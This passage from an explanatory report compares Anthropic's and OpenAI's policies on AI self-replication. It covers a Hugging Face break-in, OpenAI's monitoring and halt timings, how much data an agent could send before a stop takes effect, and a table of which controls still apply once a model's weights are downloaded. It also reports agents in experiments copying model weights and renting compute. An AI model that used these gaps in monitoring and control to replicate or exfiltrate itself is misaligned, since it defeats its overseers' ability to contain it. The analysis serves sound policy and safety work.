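Anthropic removed the threshold while the relevant skills were improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, later did far better than earlier Claude models in Air and colleagues' tests. It was installing Qwen's weights, not its own, so the result doesn't show that it would have met the original threshold.

As of July 2026, the latest version in the log was 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. Its changes concerned chemical and biological weapons, updates on the risks of individual models, and terminology. It came before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show whether that summer's incidents changed Anthropic's approach.

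### OpenAI's reasons and its response to the break-in

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework tracked "Model Autonomy" as a single category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split this up, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and making replication a research category. OpenAI's stated reason was that the threat models for replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive.

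A category can be tracked only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly made possible by advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A few AI copies that pay their own rent would fall far short of that threshold. The danger is what a large population of copies might do later, which is much harder to measure.

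OpenAI's framework lists only one potential response to replication, which is to make it a tracked category, so OpenAI would have to change its rules before the capability alone could hold up a release. The framework's definition of replication also excludes agents that rely on skills from the tracked categories. An agent that hacks its way onto new machines would largely fall under cybersecurity, while one that rents them would remain in the research category.

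OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which announced a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring. The new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The two steps could take an hour, roughly the longest time that Air and colleagues' agents needed to make a copy.

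日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, under safeguards OpenAI announced on 18 November, its research systems stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. At 1 gigabit per second, an agent could send about 4.4 GB in that time, less than a tenth of a 54 GB model. Most of the delay in stopping a model therefore comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

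Monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it, and involves examining the model's internal activity and reasoning. A cloud company renting out GPUs would need access to its customers' private data to do the same.

These changes came from concern about hacking, not about replication as such. Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited early signs of the "Critical" cybersecurity rating that Astra later received. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, a model at that level needs stronger safeguards. In its August statement, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework but didn't propose to resume tracking replication.

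### What still applies after a download

Most of these company rules lose their force when a developer publishes a model's weights:

| Measure | Does it apply to a downloaded model? |
|---|---|
| Developer's capability thresholds | Only before release |
| Developer's monitoring and halt orders | No |
| Revoking an API key for the model | No, if the copy runs its own weights |
| Cloud identity checks, quotas and spending limits | Yes, if the agent rents |
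| Closing a cloud account | Yes, for copies on that account |
| Wiping or seizing a machine | Yes, if someone finds it and has the authority |

Laws on developers can still punish a company for an unsafe release, but they can't recall the files, so the developer's last chance to prevent a problem is the test before release. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment, and testers may have to train the model further, as a malicious user could. OpenAI treats any single test as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better harnesses may come later. Zhou and Freeman's experiment with inherited notes supports this caution.

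OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability in a tracked category without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Because replication isn't a tracked category, an open model that was good only at renting computers and copying itself wouldn't trigger this clause.
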